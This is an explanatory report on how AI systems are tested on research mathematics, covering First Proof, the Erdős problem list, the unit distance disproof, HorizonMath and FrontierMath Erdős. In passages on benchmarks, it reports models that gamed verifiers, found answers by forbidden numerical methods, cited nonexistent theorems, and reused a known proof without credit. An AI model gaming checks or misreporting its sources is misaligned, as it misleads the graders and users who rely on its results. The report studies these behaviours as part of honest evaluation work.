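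OpenAI also described how people had helped. Its researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented, and they passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT to check the proofs and improve their style. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts. The model was still in training throughout. OpenAI researcher James Lee said the model solved problems 9 and 10 first, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that.

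The newsletter Silicon Reckoner, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, objects that such help broke the project's rules, which Howlett also describes as forbidding human mathematical input. The organisers did not enforce any rules in this round, and OpenAI acknowledged that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. An expert who picks the best attempt does the checking that a user would otherwise have to do. A hint about which strategy to retry goes further, because it gives the model information it might not have found alone. With either kind of help, the five proofs can't show how often the model would succeed unaided.

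Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a system built for mathematics, seems to have solved six problems, though experts disagreed about one. Its developers said no human had intervened. Between them, the two companies' systems solved about eight of the ten problems at least partly, while public models managed three, even after amateurs and mathematicians built networks of models that checked each other's work. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* suggests the difference could come from better unreleased models, better software around them, or undisclosed human help. The organisers could not tell which, so they designed the next round to find out.

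### A second round with referees

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return a proof of each, with no further contact. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems as unpublished results with human proofs of up to eight pages. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several public models for up to thirty minutes each, using a service that promised not to keep the data. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.

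Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard for two days in June to mark the proofs. Each submission carried a random animal name and went to two or three referees who knew the field. Referees could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A proof passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. The organisers told referees to treat a mathematical error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to check the result themselves.

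Four systems took part. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro worked from a single prompt. Academic teams built the other three, harnesses that call models repeatedly and have them criticise and correct the work. The table counts the editors' final verdicts.

| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
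| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro alone (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 submissions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. A 40th submission is missing because errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from returning anything on problem 6. GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved that problem, so ProofCouncil would quite likely have solved it too. Technical faults also damaged some of Momus's runs, so its score may understate what Gemini can do.

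The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as GPT-5.5 Pro alone and produced passing proofs of the same five problems. ProofCouncil was better value, with passing proofs of two problems that no other system solved, but it also spent $951 on problem 4, where the referees rejected its proof.

Several verdicts show why the proofs had to be marked as well as the answers. Problem 8 asked a yes-or-no question about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors. Three systems apparently settled on the right answer, yes, but none had an acceptable proof. Problem 5 asked whether a heat equation with random noise has at most one long-run statistical equilibrium. GPT-5.5 Pro correctly said that it does, but its proof used a result that holds from almost every starting point as if it held from every one. A program that checked only the answer would have marked the problem as solved,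 and the referees thought that a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the models would solve it. Problem 6 had taken its two authors four or five months of serious effort, and two systems solved it essentially without flaws. Problem 4 had taken the geometer Larry Guth about two weeks, at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, suggested that the unsolved problems were further from anything already published. Problem 2 fits her explanation. Richard Schwartz had spent about four years, off and on, proving how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. The problem he posed was a variant that his published theorem didn't cover, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof.

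### Who stayed out

OpenAI was the only large AI company to enter. Howlett (2026) writes in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that only OpenAI and the three academic groups agreed to the conditions. These required the underlying models to be public, which excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. In March, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, another organiser, had said that the team would need to run any private model itself. By the time of the test, the organisers had turned down offers to test internal models altogether, according to Moskowitz in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. Williams explained that a public service for mathematicians had to test models they could use.

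That doesn't explain why Google and Anthropic entered no public model. Neither seems to have given a reason in public, and Anthropic had donated money to the project. The conditions also let the organisers publish every output and log, along with the code. The companies may have disliked that or worried about an embarrassing result, but both explanations are guesses. Their public models still took part inside the academic harnesses.

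Requiring the models to be public made the results more useful to mathematicians, but the main question from February remained unanswered. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google could say how much of their internal systems' lead had come from the models and how much from human help. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own informal tests, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked the internal models to be included.

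A third round in October 2026 drew more entrants. Anthropic supplied a harness called Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, and another new entrant, Humanize, used Kimi K3, a model whose internals are public. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven from a single prompt, in a run that cost $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system, although the human proofs could now be up to twelve pages long.

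This time a wrong proof could score below zero, on a scale from −1 to 1, so that systems had a reason to withhold doubtful work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege withheld five proofs and got three of its other five right. The Kimi K3 system got none right. MerLean, a harness built on Astra and a second OpenAI model, solved four problems, while Astra alone solved seven, so adding a harness doesn't always help.

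### What human marking adds

Expert referees can grade questions that have no single right answer, such as Problem 3 of the second round. In this problem, weights that add up to 1 are each attached to a separate coin that lands heads with probability p. The task is to find every p for which the total weight on heads is at least p with probability at least p, however the weights are chosen. For example, p = 0.6 fails because with two weights of 1/2, both coins must land heads, which happens with probability only 0.36. The full answer is unknown. The mathematicians who posed the problem had proved that every p up to 10^−46 works, by linking the question to an old conjecture about sums. ProofCouncil missed that link, but proved that p works when it equals 1/k for any whole number k, or 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family appears to be new. All three referees passed the proof, though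 it did not contain the result the problem's creators had proved.

Problem 9 asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain coefficients, meaning a description of what they count. Three systems gave three different correct interpretations, none of which matched the authors' own. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was the nicest. A formal proof checker can confirm that a formula is right, but whether it counts as an interpretation, and whether that interpretation is good, is a matter of taste.

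Judging novelty also takes someone who knows the field. On problem 5, ProofCouncil used a known technical tool differently from the authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless. Referees could also recognise borrowed work. In their solutions to problem 2, two systems reused Schwartz's labels, T, B, D and H, without citing his paper, though one of them cited two much older papers on the same subject. One referee, presumably Schwartz, called it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited.

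Some citation faults are also mathematical faults. On problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Guth that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. A formal checker would have rejected this proof, since it accepts an earlier result only if somebody has proved it in the same system or openly assumed it. It would not have flagged the uncredited borrowing from Schwartz.

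Yet the second round's headline scores left out most of what only people could judge. The organisers told referees never to rate a correct, comprehensible proof lower than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The UCLA harness therefore passed problem 7 with a proof that all the referees thought unfit to publish, and ProofCouncil passed problem 2 with one that a journal would probably have rejected for plagiarism. In the third round, the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct.

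Referees sometimes disagreed, but this seems to have affected the second round's pass count less than one might expect. The disagreements the editors describe are usually between flawless and minor revisions, or between major revisions and rejection, and neither kind changes whether a proof passed. The referees had met in one room and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, so their verdicts were not fully independent. Howlett reports that some answers fell near the pass boundary, which is partly why accounts of ProofCouncil's score vary between six and seven.

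A bigger worry is that the referees may have missed errors. The models tended to write out routine steps in great detail and say little about the hard ones, sometimes only citing "standard arguments". One referee found the UCLA harness's proof of problem 6 quite difficult to check line by line, though all three judged it correct. A proof checker such as Lean would check every step mechanically, but someone would first have to translate the problem and proof into its language.

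Human marking is also expensive. Thirty referees worked for two days each, which comes to about a day and a half of expert time per submission. GPT-5.5 Pro had produced its ten proofs for $117. Williams called grading AI proofs "kind of a painful, thankless task", and the project had to pay people to do it.

Ten problems also make a very small test. The score of OpenAI's model, working alone, rose from five in the second round to seven in the third. If two equally good systems each tried ten problems and solved twelve in total, their scores would differ by two or more about 65% of the time. The problems also changed between rounds, so the rise by itself is weak evidence of progress. A round with a hundred problems would give a much clearer comparison, but it would use up a hundred unpublished results, and marking four systems' answers at the second round's rate would take 600 days of experts'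 time.

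## The Erdős problems: a public list of open questions used as a scoreboard

Each round of First Proof uses up ten unpublished results. The problems of Paul Erdős are a much larger supply of open questions, and anyone can read them on a public website.

Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, staying with friends and posing thousands of questions in papers and letters. He often offered a cash prize for a solution, from $10 to thousands of dollars. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which questions people had solved, so in early 2023 he started a list for his own use, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. He put it online with code written by ChatGPT. Where Erdős's wording was vague, Bloom chose the most sensible reading. By September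 2026 the site had 1,217 numbered problems, 652 of them open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Many of the problems are very short. Problem #242 is to determine whether, for every whole number n above 2, 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. A company can paste hundreds of such questions into a model in one batch, and an amateur can try one with a chatbot subscription. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. When somebody solves a problem, Bloom marks it as solved, so a company can announce the result in one line. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that AI labs realised the list "could effectively be a benchmark".

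### Ten "unsolved" problems in October 2025

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site and thought that problem #339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then gave GPT-5 every problem marked open and told it to search the internet for a solution. It found published solutions to ten, including #339, and partial progress on about ten more.

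Sellke announced that the ten problems had been "listed as open", which was true. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, went further. "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", he wrote in a post quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, adding that they had all been open for decades. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. The Decoder reported that Weil deleted his post and the researchers admitted the mistake.

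Some critics then made the opposite error. Olson wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own (*OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, 2025), but GPT-5 had given references, some of them hard to find. Sawhney and Sellke describe the search in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). The paper that settles #515 uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The solution to #1043 is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. For #750, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question and worked out for itself how the theorem gave partial progress on Erdős's. It also contributed a new idea to #848, which Sawhney and Sellke then settled using earlier suggestions from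 people on the site.

The same collection includes a more worrying case for anyone who uses open problems as a test. Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they believed was open, and after several wrong arguments it produced an elegant proof. They later learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, although GPT-5 Pro named his paper when they asked afresh. So a model can reproduce a known proof without citing a source, and the person who asked may announce it as new in good faith.

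### Success rates behind the headlines

Amateurs ran into the same problem. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who tests models informally, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 to solve #333. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Ten days later, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #728, a question about divisibility, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

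Later that January, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #281, another problem in number theory. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Terence Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. Then a user of Bloom's site noticed that a rarely cited theorem, apparently not available online, led to a much quicker solution, which meant the problem had been much closer to solved than anyone realised. Tao judged the model's proof "rather different" from the earlier work, so it probably wasn't a copy.

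Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven started a database, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, that records failures as well as successes. Tao has pointed out that failures mostly go unreported. The database covers Erdős problems and questions from MathOverflow, a forum for mathematicians, and most of the early attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder gives the success rate on Erdős problems as 1–2%, mostly on the easier ones. At a 2% success rate, a model would solve about 14 of the 685 problems listed as open on Bloom's site at the end of October 2025, enough for a headline every week for three months despite failing on the other 98%.

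The rate depends on how people ask. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they falsely described the problem as easier. Price also gave each proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until one seemed to hold up. A single attempt with a plain prompt therefore understates what a model can do with a persistent user.

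Companies have run larger searches. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems marked open. It had solved four of them (0.6%) and found forgotten solutions to nine more. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include old solutions and some of the 700 may not have been open.

Another Google DeepMind team avoided much of the checking by working in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran their system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and colleagues had translated into Lean. Given only the formal statement, a language model writes part of a proof, Lean returns any errors, and the model tries again. The full version of the system can pass small gaps to AlphaProof and has a cheaper model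 rank the partial proofs, so later attempts build on promising ones. It resolved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5%.

In Problem #125, A is the set of whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B is the set that do so in base 4. The question is whether sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of all whole numbers. For large N, the members of A and B up to N form roughly N^1.13 pairs, which is enough in principle. But the sums leave gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, such as 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121 and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, which add up to 206. Any other sum must use a number of at least 243, so nothing from 207 to 242 is a sum. The system's proof uses such near-matches at larger and larger scales to show that, as N grows, the share of whole numbers up to N that are sums falls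 arbitrarily close to zero again and again.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven Erdős problems, and count only four of those as unambiguously resolved. One part of #12 is still open, the system solved only a variant of #138, and the answer to part of #741 depends on what Erdős meant by "density".

The reported cost, a few hundred dollars per solved problem, leaves out the 344 failures. If every search had cost $300, the nine solutions would have cost nearly $12,000 each. The failures probably cost more than $300 each, since each one ran to a limit of 3,000 rounds. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of the failures, they found that the system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem. It also cited nonexistent lemmas as established results. Lean's check stopped these attempts from passing as proofs.

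These rates go out of date quickly. The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures, or 9%, from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that by August 2026, general-purpose models were resolving 22% to 30% of the same set, with a limit of $50 per conjecture.

### Why Bloom calls the list a poor benchmark

Bloom has criticised the use of his own list to measure AI progress. A running total counts every problem equally, but Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, in importance and in how much effort people had already spent on them.

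Neglect probably distorts the scoreboard the most. Many of the problems that AI solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them. The time since Erdős posed a question is therefore a poor measure of how long anyone has worked on it. Bloom made this point in late 2025 about #124, after an AI system solved an easier version than the one in the paper usually cited for it. He called the solution nice but very simple in hindsight, and was surprised that Erdős had missed it.

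Many of the AI solutions were also straightforward modifications of known techniques. They are still correct and new, and a model that can reliably make such modifications is useful to mathematicians. But the total number of solved problems would keep rising even if models got much better at neglected questions and no better at famous ones.

The number of problems marked "solved" can rise without any new mathematics. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly by finding old papers. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof with little human input. Tao keeps a public record that separates these kinds of help. In the data up to June 2026, *From Solvers to Research* counts more entries for literature searches, for formalization and for people working with AI than for AI working alone.

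The list's choice of subjects also favours the models. Erdős's questions are mostly outside category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Bloom told Physics World in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in that field.

A wide range of difficulty could be an advantage, since a test with both easy and hard questions can track models for longer, but somebody has to grade the questions by difficulty. Bloom's list has no grades, so #1196, the problem behind Price's best-known result, counts for as much as #124. Problem #1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. In spring 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt about it, and the model solved the problem, which accomplished mathematicians had tried and failed to solve over 60 years, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

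The list's popularity has created another problem for Bloom, as people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that one AI has written and another has checked. He told Quanta Magazine that no human has read them or is going to.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, problem #90 on the list. This problem doesn't fit Bloom's description of a neglected question. Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Erdős had offered $300 for a solution and raised the prize to $500 in 1995, according to The Washington Post.

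The question is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, since each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points. In 1946 Erdős found a better way to use a grid. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point of a grid of whole numbers has 16 others at distance √65 (apart from points near the edge). Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1, so a large grid has about 8n pairs. Other numbers give more neighbours, but at larger distances, so they need a larger grid. The best choice gives about

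n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1 + ε).

The counterexample starts from the reason 65 works so well. A grid point (a, b) can be written as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Here 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a number of length √65. There are four ways to pick the factors, and quarter turns put each result in four positions, which gives 16 numbers of that length. Each further prime that splits doubles the choices, but the primes get larger and so does the distance.

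OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. In larger systems, called number fields, one ordinary prime can split into many factors. The number of choices then grows exponentially with the field's degree, which measures its size. The elements of such a system form a grid in a space of many dimensions. The construction takes the grid points in a bounded region and keeps one complex coordinate of each, which gives a point in the plane. In the fields the proof uses, a number that has length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a grid point therefore moves the corresponding point in the plane by exactly one unit and keeps the grid point in or near the region.

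The number of points also grows exponentially with the degree, and some of the choices get lost. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of larger and larger fields in which the losses don't grow too fast. Number theorists already had one, called an infinite class field tower. It gives sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances, for some fixed positive ε and arbitrarily large n, which contradicts the conjecture.

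Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom and Alon, checked the proof and wrote a shorter version. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the ingredients to earlier work. People had used the same towers in coding theory, and the idea of looking for counterexamples in number fields wasn't entirely new, but letting the degree grow without limit was. Most experts had believed the conjecture, which may be why nobody had pushed the idea that far. The model wrote "Number fields deserve a closer look" in its reasoning, after noting that the best arrangements might need enormously complicated algebraic numbers.

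The improvement is tiny in practice. In the nine mathematicians' worked example, ε is about 6 × 10^−38. Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine, later raised it to 0.014114. Even with that value, n^0.014114 is only about 1.2 for a million points. The best known upper limit, n^(4/3), is still much higher, so the true growth rate remains unknown.

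After the October episode, OpenAI took care to show this proof to mathematicians before announcing it, including the one who had corrected Weil. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, announced in July that he was leaving academia for OpenAI, but the result doesn't depend on his endorsement. A later project formalized the proof in Lean. According to Epoch AI, the 18-page argument took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of the code was needed for a deep theorem that the paper could cite but Lean's library didn't yet contain.

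The model's success rate is much less clear. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that the company had tried on "a collection of Erdős problems", but does not give the size of the collection or the number of failures. The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the writing. OpenAI also measured how often its models could solve this problem with different amounts of computing, but only after it knew a solution existed.

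Bloom calls the solutions to #90, #146 and #183 "a watershed moment". All three problems were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had written many papers with partial results on them. His complaint about neglect doesn't apply to them, because somebody would probably have found an easy solution if one had existed. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance proof without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. Bloom was more reserved, answering "a moderated yes" to whether the proof had taught mathematicians something about geometry. Soon afterwards, he and three colleagues used related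 techniques to disprove a version of another well-known Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

None of this makes the whole list a better benchmark. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026, but the site's total of 565 solved problems doesn't show which ones they are. For Epoch AI's controlled test, FrontierMath Erdős, he has since picked 68 of the open problems he considers most important and difficult. Alon, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems himself, has stopped trying, telling Quanta Magazine that "once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore."

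## Open conjectures under controlled conditions: FrontierMath Erdős and similar tests

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the written version of Tao's lecture to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, lists what is usually missing when somebody announces that AI has solved an open problem. Companies publicise successes but not failures, which produces reporting bias. They often leave out how many attempts they made and how much computing they used. It is also often unclear how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems, so readers can't tell from an announcement whether a rival's model, or an older one, could have done as well.

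Suppose a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems. It may have tried 20 problems or 1,000. If each attempt cost $300 and future problems are similar, the two cases look like this:

| | 20 problems tried | 1,000 problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 1% |
| Cost per solution | $600 | $30,000 |
| Expected solutions from 20 new problems | 10 | 0.2 |

A mathematician with an unsolved problem should clearly try the first model, whereas the second would probably waste $300.

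A controlled test fixes the list of problems in advance, gives every model the same budget and counts the failures. Answers are hard to mark because an unsolved problem has no answer key. Most benchmarks of open problems therefore ask for either an object that a program can check or a proof in Lean.

### Asking for an object

Some open problems have a wide generator–verifier gap, meaning that a solution would be hard to find but easy to check. The solution would be a definite object, such as a graph or a table of numbers. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems with this gap, including ten with known solutions that serve as calibration.

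One problem asks for three 10 × 10 grids filled with the digits 0 to 9. Each digit must appear once in every row and every column, and when any two grids are overlaid, each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits must appear exactly once. A program can check three grids almost instantly, but nobody knows whether three such grids exist.

Other problems ask for a construction that beats a published record, or for an exact formula for a number that people can only compute approximately. One integral, for example, has the value 1.77425… and had no known formula. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

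Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. The checking program normally requires 20, which is strong evidence but not proof. The number e^(π√163), for instance, agrees with a whole number to about 29 significant digits and is not a whole number.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on HorizonMath, solving 13 problems (11.5%). Seven were calibration problems, so it solved 6 of the 103 unsolved ones, or about 6%. Models often found the right number by a forbidden method, such as numerical integration, which produces the digits without a formula. HorizonMath uses a second language model to screen out these answers. GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex gave 50 such answers and 10 acceptable ones. Without the screen, it would have scored 53% instead of 9%.

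Sometimes no program can tell a real solution from a fake. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, collected 29 open problems that ask for a rule explaining a family of polynomials. A solved example concerns paths made of n steps north and n steps east that never go below the diagonal. For n = 3 there are five paths, and the polynomial is

1 + 2q + q² + q³

Counting the whole squares between each path and the diagonal gives 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. One path has no squares, two have one square, one has two and one has three, as the coefficients require. But a program could also list the five paths in any order and assign them those same five numbers, which would match the polynomial just as well without explaining anything.

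The team therefore has a language model judge whether each rule that passes the program is natural, and mathematicians review what remains. The public GPT-6 Astra, with two hours per problem, produced nothing that got past the judge. It often stopped working on the mathematics and tried to fool the checker. OpenAI's internal models returned proposals for 21 problems. The team considers 10 of these genuine and says that at least 4 rely on cheating. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's runs, so the difference between none and ten could come from better models, better software or much more computing.

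Epoch AI also has a benchmark of this type, called FrontierMath: Open Problems. By July 2026 it had 50 problems, each with its own verifier. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that the share of unsolvable problems is "very likely at least 10% and probably (hopefully) less than 40%". That would be between 5 and 20 of the 50 problems.

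Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem and retires a problem once AI has solved it, so it publishes no percentage scores. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows how much the list of problems depends on judgement. In July Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might miss correct solutions. It also removed a problem about hypergraphs, the first on the list that AI had solved, which it judged not notable enough. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* had presented it as a real research problem that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

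Human and AI contributions are also hard to separate. After a team used AI to solve a problem about the Mathieu group M23, one member said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI at first credited the solution to people. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone. Since June, the site has also not shown failed attempts, which brings back some of the reporting bias a benchmark is supposed to remove.

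OpenAI is the only organisation that has bought access to the verifiers. This matters less than its access to the original FrontierMath solutions, because a verifier for an unsolved problem contains no solution to memorise. A company could still use a verifier to score huge numbers of attempts automatically, but any object it found that way would be a real discovery.

### Asking for a proof

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and no single object would settle them. Other benchmarks therefore state each conjecture in Lean and ask the model to prove either the conjecture or its negation. This makes a false conjecture as fair a task as a true one. (In principle, Lean's axioms might be too weak to settle a conjecture either way, in which case the task would be impossible.)

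*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection, maintained by Google DeepMind, that includes 1,642 open conjectures written in Lean. Contributors have so far corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended problem. AI provers help find these mistakes, since an unexpectedly easy proof often means the statement is wrong. The team also audited a fixed set of 100 statements that were not open problems and found that at least 14 did not match their source. Of these, four were impossible to prove as written, and only three were weaker than intended, which could give a model undeserved credit.

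The same team froze a set of 100 open conjectures as a benchmark. Three Google systems, run on modest budgets, solved none. Seventeen of the conjectures have since changed status, three because someone found an existing solution in the literature. Those three were already solved when the team froze the set, so a model could have seen the solutions in training.

For its Erdős benchmark, Epoch AI uses comparator to check that each submission proves exactly the trusted statement and doesn't change any definition the statement depends on. Otherwise a model could redefine "prime" and make a hard conjecture trivial. The proof can use only Lean's three standard axioms, so it can't assume what it is supposed to prove. Comparator also replays the entire proof through Lean's kernel rather than relying on the result from the model's own copy of Lean. The model works in a sealed environment with no internet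 access, and only its proof file leaves that environment.

A false proof could pass these checks only if the kernel, the comparator or the software that isolates them had a bug. A wrongly translated conjecture is a more likely source of error. The checks also don't show whether the proof contains a new idea or whether anyone understands it.

Lean can also make models look weaker than they are. A model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it, especially if the argument cites a deep theorem that Lean's library lacks, as the unit distance proof did. The model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, although mathematicians would often accept this as a sufficient answer for now.

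### FrontierMath Erdős

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose only open problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He set no upper limit on difficulty. The list includes the question of whether there is an odd covering system (a set of evenly spaced sequences, all with different odd spacings above 1, that together cover every whole number) and a conjecture from combinatorics about "sunflowers", families of sets in which every pair has the same overlap.

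His choices became 68 Lean conjectures covering 65 problems. Three of the conjectures come from one problem, which asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so each possibility became its own conjecture, and proving one would settle all three. Seven other problems concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, so a single insight might solve several. Formal Conjectures already contained 50 of the Lean statements. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

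Each model got one attempt per conjecture, without hints and with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could run code, check its Lean proofs, delegate work to copies of itself and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved none.

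Two solutions against none is weak evidence that one model is better. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, one model would get both about half the time. But Epoch AI later ran Astra eight more times on the two problems it had solved, and Astra succeeded every time for less than $300. The other four models had failed in all eight of their attempts at the same problems. So Astra is better at these two, though that doesn't show how large its lead is on the rest.

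In those later runs, which used larger budgets and varied software, Astra also solved three more problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem #1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

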